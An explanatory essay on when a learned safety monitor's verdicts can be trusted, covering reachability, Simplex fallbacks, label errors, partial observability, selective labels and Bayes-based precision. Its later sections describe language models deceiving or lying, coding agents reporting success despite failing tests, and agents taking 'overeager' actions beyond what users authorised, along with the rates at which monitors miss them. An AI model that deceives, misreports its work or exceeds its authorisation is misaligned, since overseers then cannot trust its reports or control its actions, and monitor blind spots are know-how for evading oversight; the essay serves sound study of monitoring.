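# When to trust a safety monitor: judging whether a learned classifier's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts can be relied on

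## What a safety monitor's verdict says and what trusting it means

A safety monitor observes another system as it runs and labels that system's states or actions safe or unsafe. The monitored system may be an aircraft's flight controller, a robot, or a language model that answers questions and operates software. Each label is a verdict, and an "unsafe" verdict normally triggers a fallback such as a backup controller, a stop or a human check.

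Engineers wrote the older monitors by hand. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, for example, projects the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre, and flies that manoeuvre once the path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 it pulled a jet out of a dive after the student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

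To build a learned monitor, developers collect cases with known labels and train a classifier, often a neural network, to reproduce those labels and to label new cases. It will get some of the new cases wrong, and a "safe" verdict looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so anyone acting on the verdicts needs a way to tell when to rely on them.

### What "unsafe" means

A state describes everything about the monitored system that affects what it does next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The designer defines a set of unsafe states, such as every state in which the car is touching a wall. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) calls the damaging states mishap states, and places a class of hazardous states between them and the operational states in which the system does its normal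 work.

A monitor that detects only mishaps warns too late to prevent them. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. It can still stop if it is 30 metres from a wall, but at 20 metres a crash is unavoidable even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that, for a car with a maximum deceleration of one unit, the highest speed from which it can stop within distance $d$ is $\sqrt{2d}$.

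So the useful question looks ahead. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, state it as time-bounded reachability. Given a set $D$ of unsafe states, a present state $x$ and a time limit $T$, the system can reach $D$ from $x$ if it has at least one possible trajectory $\rho$ such that

$$\rho(0)=x \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(t)\in D \ \text{ for some } t\in[0,T].$$

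On this definition "unsafe" means that the system can get into $D$ from here within time $T$, and "safe" means that it cannot.

If $T$ is too short, the monitor's warnings come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the car is again 20 metres from the wall and $T$ is half a second. The car covers about ten metres in that time, so "safe" is the correct verdict, although the crash is already certain. A car that holds its speed covers its 25-metre stopping distance in 1.25 seconds, so $T$ needs to be at least that long.

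Hobbs and colleagues define safety as a property of a system together with its controller, so the same state may be safe if the driver brakes hard and unsafe if the driver keeps going. The present controller might therefore reach $D$ from a state where a backup controller could still keep the system out of it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. It also describes a common rule for switching to the backup in time, which is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin that reflects how far the state can move in one time step, and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

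### Why developers train a classifier for this

Exact answers are hard to get even offline. Engineers often model such systems as hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes, like a car changing gear. For all but fairly restricted classes of these models, time-bounded reachability is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle it in every case, as Phan, Paoletti and colleagues note in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018). Existing tools therefore approximate. Some search for a trajectory into the unsafe set, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Others compute a region larger than the one the system can really reach, so the system may be safe even if that region overlaps the unsafe set. In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti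 (2023) treat every such "unknown" pessimistically, as unsafe.

A learned monitor can also be much faster than a solver. Bortolussi and colleagues used a solver called dReal to label states of a cruise controller and of a set of three water tanks, which took about 0.9 seconds per state for the cruise controller and 2.4 seconds for the tanks. Their learned monitor needed about two milliseconds on the same systems, including a check on whether to accept its own prediction. Faster hardware only partly solves the solver's speed problem, because a controller needs its answer by a fixed deadline. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, still describe tight reachability methods for nonlinear systems as typically too intensive to run online.

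The solution is to do the slow work beforehand. Phan and colleagues sampled states and labelled them with an oracle, a slow but dependable source of labels. Their oracle was a model checker (a program that examines all the behaviours a mathematical model allows) or, for systems whose present state fully determines their future, a simulator. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the oracle's answers. On six benchmark systems, the best networks labelled between 99.25% and 99.98% of new states correctly, in about a millisecond each.

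Instead of learning a classifier, Jäger and colleagues precompute regions from which a robot's backup controller provably recovers. Their switching logic then takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Where engineers can compute such a region, there seems to be little reason to prefer a classifier. But the methods for finding these regions generally scale badly to complex systems with many variables, according to Hobbs and colleagues, and the regions may be far smaller than the true safe set, in which case the backup controller takes over when nothing is wrong.

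### The monitoring loop and the Simplex architecture

A learned monitor repeatedly takes in an observation and computes a score, a number that rises with the apparent danger. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict is "unsafe" and the fallback takes over from the monitored system. Otherwise, the verdict is "safe" and the monitored system stays in control. Lowering the threshold produces more "unsafe" verdicts without retraining.

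The standard pattern for the fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed so that factories and defence systems could replace control software without shutting down. It pairs a complex, high-performing but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup, and a decision module switches between them. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted their own bugs into the control software but could not degrade the control.

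In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. If a check finds the list out of order, or the program overruns its time, a slow program with a proof of correctness does the sorting instead. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which a secondary controller, built on the 747's older control laws, can stabilise it.

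The sorting example works because checking a sorted list is quick and exact. For a physical system, the equivalent check means solving the reachability problem, and using a classifier instead weakens the whole arrangement. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) argues that Simplex is appealing because engineers never have to verify the learned controller, only the backup and the switching condition, which are both small and deterministic. If a neural network replaces the switching condition, only the backup is still verified, and even a flawless backup can take over too late.

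Despite this, engineers have not abandoned the pattern. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) use Simplex as the runtime layer of their scheme for vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose networks.

The monitor's measurements can also be unreliable. Al-Eryani studies mobile networks, where many measurements come from handsets that an attacker may own. He proves that an attacker who controls enough measurement channels can make a safe sequence of events and an unsafe one produce identical readings. A monitor that relies only on those channels then cannot tell the two apart, however well it did in testing.

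### Three kinds of learned monitor

Phan and colleagues trained a network to classify the states of a physical system as safe or unsafe. Its input is the state itself, which is two numbers for a pendulum and 29 for the benchmark helicopter model, and "unsafe" means exactly that the system can reach a state defined as unsafe from the current one. Bortolussi and colleagues extended this classifier into neural predictive monitoring, which adds an estimate of uncertainty to each verdict.

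Other monitors watch a perception network, which turns camera images or other sensor data into estimates of its surroundings. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes such a monitor for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway while taxiing. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which must stay within 5 metres. The safety metric is the true distance minus 5 metres, so a value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor uses recent values of the metric, the network's recent estimates, and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun to forecast a probability distribution for the metric over the next moments. It bases its warnings on the high, unsafe end of that distribution rather than on the average.

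This monitor predicts danger to the aircraft rather than errors in the network. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance, so the error puts nobody at risk.

A third sort of classifier screens the text that goes into or comes out of a language model, or the actions of an agent built on one. *Shieldstral* (2026) poses a yes/no question about a piece of content, for example whether it promotes violence. The model assigns numbers $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ to the two possible answers, and the score is

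$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

with a threshold of 0.5. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for language models that work in Bangla, has a middle option. It refuses a prompt whose unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends a prompt to review if a separate uncertainty score reaches 0.45, and allows the rest. For agents, the classifier may replace a person's approval, as when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, routes each call to an outside tool through a classifier instead of prompting the user, an arrangement described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

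For text, there is usually no equation of motion or model checker to supply the labels, so the written question and the labelled examples define "unsafe". This definition is much looser than reachability.

### Errors, base rates and scores

A miss is an unsafe case that the monitor labels safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that it labels unsafe. Statisticians call them false negatives and false positives, with "unsafe" as the positive class. Phan and colleagues calculate the miss rate by dividing the number of misses by the number of all test states, while many other authors divide by the number of unsafe states only. If 100 of 10,000 test states are unsafe and the monitor misses ten, the miss rate is 0.1% by the first convention and 10% by the second.

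Which error is worse depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast an elevator door sensor, which must hardly ever miss a person but can raise false alarms fairly freely, with the F-16 system, where needless interruptions are such a serious problem that false alarms must be very rare.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe. If it is one in a thousand, a monitor that labels everything safe is right 99.9% of the time and misses every unsafe case, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a monitor catches unsafe cases.

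A score is a calibrated probability if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases that score 0.8 turn out to be unsafe. *Shieldstral*'s score lies between 0 and 1, but its formula doesn't ensure that it is calibrated. Neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns against using a network's raw scores to detect failures.

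All of these figures come from a set of test cases. Distribution shift is any difference between those cases and the ones the monitor receives in use. Ferreira and colleagues mention fog, failing sensors, and a pedestrian detector trained in summer that is then used on people in winter clothes. Their definition is narrower and covers only changes in the inputs that leave the rule connecting inputs to labels unchanged.

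### What it means to trust a verdict

Trusting a verdict means acting on it without checking further. This can be right for some of a monitor's verdicts and wrong for others.

Average accuracy is the basis for trusting a monitor as a whole, but trusting a particular verdict requires evidence about similar cases. A monitor with 99.9% accuracy may still be wrong most of the time in some small region, perhaps close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states. If an operator's system is in that region, the average is no reason to trust the verdict. Conversely, a mediocre monitor can be entirely dependable on easy cases.

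Trust in "safe" also has to be judged separately from trust in "unsafe". Acting on a mistaken "safe" verdict (a miss) leaves the monitored system in control and the harm goes ahead, while acting on a mistaken "unsafe" verdict (a false alarm) interrupts the system and brings in the fallback unnecessarily. Phan and colleagues could adjust the threshold to favour false alarms over misses, which makes "safe" more dependable and "unsafe" less so.

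The F-16 system suggests that even a cautious designer should limit false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when no collision is imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. Its developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

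The steps for judging a monitor are ordered by what each one assumes. Labels come first, because an error rate measured against wrong labels is worthless. With sound labels, one can measure the rates of misses and false alarms and combine them with the base rate of unsafe cases to find how often each verdict is right. Because these measurements come from a finite sample, the next step is to put a statistical bound on the miss rate. That bound applies only to the average, so identifying which individual verdicts are doubtful is a separate step. Where a mathematical model of the monitored system exists, it may allow a proof about the monitor itself. The statistical results hold only while conditions resemble those of the test, so someone has to watch for distribution shift, including shift caused by the monitored system's own behaviour. The operator can then decide which verdicts to act on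 at once, which to check further, and what the fallback should be.

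## Check that the labels mean what you need

A classifier trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the errors. If the test labels contain the same errors, the classifier scores well for repeating them, and more testing against those labels won't reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to examine where the labels came from and what they leave out.

### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

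The simplest source of labels is a simulator, but its labels are only as accurate as its model of the system. If the simulated brakes are slightly stronger than the real ones, some cars that are bound to crash get the label "safe". For systems with randomness, engineers can run many simulations and apply a statistical test, which has its own error rate, as Cairoli and colleagues note.

Model checkers can handle systems with many possible futures, but they sometimes answer "unknown", which Cairoli and colleagues count as unsafe. They do this because a state wrongly labelled unsafe only trains the monitor to raise a false alarm, while a state wrongly labelled safe trains it to miss a danger and keeps testing from revealing the miss. A tool that searches for dangerous trajectories returns either such a trajectory or "unknown", so under this rule it can never supply a "safe" label. The safe examples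 have to come from a tool that overestimates the region the system can reach.

Labeling unknown states "unsafe" also distorts the measured error rates. Suppose 10,000 test states include 100 that are truly unsafe and 100 that are safe but whose result was "unknown", so 200 have the label "unsafe". A monitor flags all the unknown states and misses ten of the truly unsafe ones. Its measured miss rate is 10 in 200, or 5%, but its real miss rate is 10 in 100, or 10%. Its 100 false alarms on the unknown states are counted as correct. Developers should therefore report how many labels were unknown.

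Human annotators can judge things that nobody has managed to write as an equation, but they are slow and expensive. A speaker in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that closely checking a single transcript from a coding agent for deception could cost thousands of dollars.

One way to save effort is to label whole runs instead of single steps. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a model on runs that each have one label, safe or unsafe, and have it work out which steps were to blame. It estimates the probability that the run is still safe after each step, and the step's score is the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one:

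$$\hat P^{\Delta}_t=\frac{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}.$$

If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at one step, that step scores one third and is treated as largely to blame. Scores cannot exceed 1, so a later good action never makes up for an earlier bad one. In the experiments, a script labelled the data using a known rule, so the results don't show how well the method works when human labellers make mistakes. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) uses an even sparser signal, a supervisor's command to stop. Its method needs a probabilistic model of how supervisors behave to infer which states were dangerous.

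A language model with a written policy can label transcripts far more cheaply than people can. However, its mistakes are harder to average out, because asking the same model again tends to produce the same mistake. It may also be applying a different policy from the one its deployer has in mind. Statistics on the labels alone can't reveal a consistent bias. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that if one group of patients has a higher recorded rate of disease, you can't tell from the data whether the patients differ or the labelling does. Finding out usually takes domain experts or a planned study. A modest version of this for a monitor is to have experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels.

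### Unsafe states that the specification omits

Even a perfect oracle can only label states according to the designer's list of unsafe states. If that list leaves something out, every label can match it and the monitor will still pass dangerous states.

Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, study this problem in a controller that learns by trial and error. They worry that a rule written at design time may become wrong after the environment changes or the machine is damaged. They call unsafe states that the rule labels safe "hidden unsafe states".

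Their example is an inverted pendulum, a one-metre, two-kilogram bar that the controller must keep upright by pushing left or right with a force of two newtons. The bar's weight is nearly twenty newtons, so once it leans far enough, or swings outwards fast enough, the controller can't stop it from falling. A rule that flags the bar only when it has nearly fallen would miss many of these cases.

Ro and colleagues add a second learner, the Safety Estimator, beside the controller. It learns from the imperfect monitor's outputs, estimates which other states are unsafe, and masks actions it classifies as dangerous so that the controller avoids them. To do this, they modify the Bellman equation, the standard reinforcement learning rule that relates a state's value to the values of the states that follow it. A rule of this kind lets a flagged violation count against the earlier states that led to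 it. Violations fell by 37%, and the controller learned faster.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small simulated system, and nearly two thirds of the violations remained. The estimator also gets its evidence from the monitor, so it seems unlikely to discover a kind of harm that the monitor never flags. Ro and colleagues left open how to ensure that the estimated unsafe set covers every unsafe state. Without that assurance, the estimator could still call an unsafe state "safe." They were also still working on how to feed what the estimator had learned back into the monitor.

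Labels can omit something quite mundane. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained filters to stop a ball from hitting things in a simulated maze. Each action is five pushes, after which the ball brakes. The training labels counted collisions during braking but not during the pushes. The researchers corrected the definition for their evaluation, but they had already trained the filters on the old one.

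Low and Kumar's approach doesn't require anyone to list the constraints or know how many there are. It does require someone who can recognise a bad run, and data that includes runs that went wrong in the relevant way.

### Dangers that the monitor's input does not show

A label can also be right but impossible to predict from the monitor's input. The braking car from the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but about 56 from 30 metres per second. If it is 30 metres from the wall, it is safe at the lower speed and certain to crash at the higher one. A single photograph looks the same in both cases, so a monitor that receives only the photograph must give the same verdict for both and will be wrong about one of them.

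Control engineers call this partial observability. A second photograph taken a moment later would reveal the car's speed. For the same reason, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, give their monitor a sequence of recent observations. They simulate the system to label its true states, then add the noise and gaps that the real sensors would have. They train two kinds of monitor on this data. The end-to-end version uses one network to map observations directly to a verdict. The two-step version first reconstructs the sequence of states and then classifies it. A final round of training adjusts both parts together so that the classifier adapts to small errors in the reconstructions.

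On six benchmark systems, accuracy exceeded 99% in most cases. The two-step version tended to do better, perhaps because it learns from the true states as well as the final labels. Both versions need the missing information to be somewhere in the observations, and for some dangers it isn't there.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety monitor on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot used a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. The monitor, called a latent safety filter, used those numbers to keep the wax from going above 72°C. A colour camera shows temperature poorly. With an infrared camera as well, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but with colour images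 alone it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. The colour-only filter did intervene, but the recovery behaviour it had learned usually left the pan on the hotplate.

Accuracy gave a misleadingly good picture of the colour camera. A simple classifier working from its images labelled 87% of cases correctly, though only 63% when Kim and colleagues averaged its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases. They also estimated the mutual information between the observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$,

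$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains after seeing the observation. Colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images about 80%. A developer can run this check before building the monitor, as long as the labels come from a better sensor than the monitor will have.

To fix this, Kim and colleagues trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. But the training added no information about the current temperature, and the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with infrared input.

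Sometimes the input contains the necessary information, but the network discards it. Mootz and colleagues tested filters in a maze with a randomly placed block that the camera could see. They set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter that used the world model's latent representation met that target overall but accepted 15% of the dangerous actions involving the block. The overall figure hid this problem because most dangers came from the walls. The researchers then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter did not distinguish the dangerous scene from the safe one in any of the pairs.

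Mootz and colleagues prove that a better classifier cannot fix this, because two states with the same latent get the same verdict for the same action. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the resulting filter separated 10% of the pairs. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels did much better. It separated 86% of the pairs, accepted 3% of the block dangers, and refused about half as many safe actions. A second encoder can recover information the first one discarded, but only if the camera recorded it.

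Where the gap remains, the monitor has to be cautious. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) examines when a safety proof based on the latent still holds for the real system. Mootz and colleagues describe the margin this requires, which is the largest difference in safety between states that share a latent. For the photographed car, a monitor that assumes 20 metres per second when the speed might be 30 must allow an extra 31 metres, which amounts to treating every car as if it were travelling at 30.

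### Labels that nobody can settle

Many monitors for language models have to detect things that are much less clear-cut than whether a ball touched a wall. Deception is the best-studied example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. An annotator therefore can't label a statement as deceptive just because it is false. They also have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

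Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell whether a model is being deliberately deceptive. The behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something similar. The model may also be playing a part. A prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, and the model wrote its reply with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label that reply dishonest, although the model seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

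The third difficulty is that a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, a simple instruction to stop roleplaying almost always ended the personas in the MASK prompts. So when Gemini said it was Qwen, it may have been sincerely mistaken.

A common way to label lies is to ask a question neutrally, record the answer as the model's belief, and then apply pressure. *Telling FIBS* (2026) keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer in all ten of ten neutral attempts. This guards well against random variation, but it can't rule out that the pressure changed the model's belief.

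*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the labelling method matters. The researchers first looked for contradictions between neutral and pressured answers, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about each case. About 25% of the labels changed, so a detector that matched the first set perfectly would have agreed with the second on only about three quarters of the cases. For "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently if it believes it wrote the message, 46% of the labels changed. Some apparent lies were probably random changes of answer. The researchers preferred the reviewed labels but found even their best ones difficult to trust.

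Another approach is to train a model to lie, so that the developer knows in advance whether it is lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One translates a user's sentence into French with feminine endings because it believes the user is a woman, but denies holding that belief when asked.

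On these models, a judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while three detectors that didn't read it scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues warn that this comparison favours the judge, since they selected models whose lies were readable in the reasoning. Labelling a statement as a lie is circular, because it requires proving that the model holds a contrary belief, which is already a form of lie detection. Smith and colleagues object to using written reasoning as the source of labels, because any deception the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest".

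Developers may be better off choosing a narrower, checkable label. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, instructs its judge to find deception only if five conditions hold. An outsider must be able to verify the material fact at issue, the agent must have seen the evidence for it, and the agent's report must contradict or omit it. The report must also be capable of misleading the reader's next decision, and the judge must have ruled out ordinary errors, infrastructure failures and honest disclosure. By this standard, an agent that leaves a test failing is deceptive if it saw the failure and reported success, but not merely because the test fails.

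This replaces most of the argument about beliefs with a question about records, but it also limits the monitor's verdict to misreporting of that kind. Whether that is enough depends on how the monitor is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a detector as one auditing tool among many and using it to support confident claims about what a model believes. For the first use, it may be enough to show that the detector helps catch bad behaviour. The second needs labels that nobody yet knows how to obtain reliably.

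Developers must avoid training a classifier on a convenient label and then reading its verdict as something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports on probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activity) trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones. When applied to the model's own answers in a game, the probes did not consistently rank actual lies above truthful answers.

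### What a blocked action would have done

When a monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm, so that label is lost. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the familiar example of lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

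Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions. The monitor blocks 300 and allows 9,700, of which ten cause harm. Those records fit very different monitors:

| Unsafe actions among the 300 blocked | Base rate | Share of unsafe actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100% | 300 |
| 90 | 1% | 10% | 210 |
| 300 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0 |

The operator sees ten harmful actions in every case, so they can't tell a useless monitor from a very good one. Retraining on these records can make the problem worse. If developers label every blocked action "unsafe", they train the next version on the monitor's false alarms as if they were correct.

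The problem is milder when the label doesn't depend on what happens next. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) places human annotators' labels in this category. An annotator can still read a blocked message and decide whether it breaks the policy. A blocked command to delete files is harder to judge, because the harm depends on what the files were and whether anyone had a copy.

The most direct remedy is to record the monitor's verdicts without acting on them. Kim and colleagues did this with a robot that tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. They switched off the filter's interventions, let the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times, and compared the predictions with what happened. The model that used only colour images had predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. They could run this test because spilt rice is harmless. Few operators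 could justify doing the same with a car or with an agent that has access to customers' accounts.

If carrying out a blocked action could cause real harm, a simulator can continue from the moment of the intervention and show what the action would have led to. Mootz and colleagues took their labels from simulated runs, so they had an outcome for every proposed action, including those a filter would block. For a software agent, an evaluator can run the blocked command in an isolated copy of the system, but differences between the copy and the real system can make the labels wrong.

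If simulation or expert review is too expensive to use on every action, the operator can audit a random sample. Suppose auditors check 60 of the 300 blocked actions and find 18 unsafe. Each audited action represents five, so the estimate is 90 unsafe blocked actions and a miss rate of 10%. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%, which is still far narrower than the range in the table.

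The random draw matters because a fixed threshold leaves no labelled cases above it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that every type of case has some chance of being labelled, and that this chance depends only on recorded information. A random audit makes both assumptions true by design. Without them, reweighting the cases that got through can do little to make up for the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decisions.

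One option is to use experts' decisions as substitute labels where the experts consistently agree, which helps only if they are right. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreement, since one decision-maker may approve a case that another would reject, which lets its outcome be observed. An operator with several monitors could do this by assigning cases to them at random, if the more permissive monitors are safe enough to use.

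The example also assumes that all the harm caused by the 9,700 allowed actions was discovered. A leaked password or a subtle bug may go unnoticed for months, so auditors need to sample "safe" verdicts as well. This sample must be much larger, because if ten of the 9,700 actions were unsafe, a random draw of 100 would most likely contain none of them.

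## Measure the error rates and work out what a verdict is worth

Testing a monitor on correctly labelled cases gives its miss rate (the share of unsafe cases it passes) and its false alarm rate (the share of safe cases it flags). To work out how likely a verdict is to be correct, an operator also needs the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are unsafe. If unsafe cases are rare, a monitor that wrongly flags only one safe case in 250 can still be wrong in most of its "unsafe" verdicts.

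### Bayes' rule for verdicts

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $m$ the share of unsafe cases the monitor misses, and $f$ the share of safe cases it wrongly flags as unsafe. $U$ means "the case is unsafe", and $+$ and $-$ stand for the verdicts "unsafe" and "safe".

A randomly chosen case is unsafe and gets an "unsafe" verdict with probability $\pi(1-m)$. It is safe and gets an "unsafe" verdict with probability $(1-\pi)f$. There is no other way to get that verdict, so the chance that it is right is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. The same reasoning gives the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong:

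$$P(U\mid +)=\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f},\qquad P(U\mid -)=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule. Statisticians call the first quantity precision, or positive predictive value.

For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

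Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe. A million actions then include 1,000 unsafe ones, of which the classifier blocks 830 and misses 170. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,000 safe actions, which is 3,996. In all, it blocks 4,826 actions, of which only 17% are unsafe. (The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence.) Of the 995,174 actions it allows, 170 are unsafe, or about one in 5,900.

It helps to restate this in odds, because the monitor's contribution then separates from the base rate:

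$$\frac{P(U\mid +)}{1-P(U\mid +)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-m}{f}.$$

For auto mode the last factor is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208. An "unsafe" verdict therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about 208. This is strong evidence, but if the odds start at 1 to 999, danger is still less likely than not. A "safe" verdict multiplies the odds by $m/(1-f)$, about 0.17, which makes danger about six times less likely.

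With the same two error rates, the value of a verdict changes greatly with the base rate:

| Share of actions that are unsafe | "Unsafe" verdicts that are right | "Safe" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 1 in 580 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 59,000 |

An "unsafe" verdict is more likely right than wrong only if at least one action in about 209 is unsafe.

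When unsafe cases are rare, reducing false alarms improves the precision of "unsafe" verdicts far more than reducing misses does. Auto mode's classifier has a fast first stage, which is instructed to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags. On its own, the first stage misses only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocks 8.5% of safe ones, so at a base rate of one in 1,000, only about 1% of its "unsafe" verdicts would be right. Adding the second stage would raise that to 17%, but it would also raise the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong from one in 13,900 to one in 5,900.

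### Finding a realistic base rate

The share of unsafe cases in a test set usually depends on how the set was built. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Precision figures from such tests don't carry over to a deployment where attacks are rare.

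Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because it doesn't depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing detectors but nearly useless for judging whether an alert is correct. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a base rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

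Some authors do pick a base rate and apply Bayes' rule. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model judging agents' behaviour catches 95.4% of rogue cases and falsely flags 5.6% of safe ones. Because only 8.1% of the test cases are rogue, 60% of its alerts are correct. A pattern-matching guard in the same test catches 86% of rogue cases but flags 78% of safe ones. Only 8.9% of its alerts are correct, barely above the base rate, so an alert from it is very weak evidence that a case is rogue.

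*StepShield* calls a misbehaviour rate of 8.1% realistic, and the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on that rate. At one in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the language model's alerts would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions before a model takes them, also uses about 8%. According to a footnote, this is the rate of malicious queries from users, used as the closest available stand-in for misbehaviour by models. At 8%, auto mode's "unsafe" verdicts would be right 95% of the time.

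An operator also can't read the base rate directly from the number of blocked actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the monitor, which blocked seven. The monitor had caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. If it catches real ones equally well, and all seven blocks were correct, the 720 actions included about eight unsafe ones.

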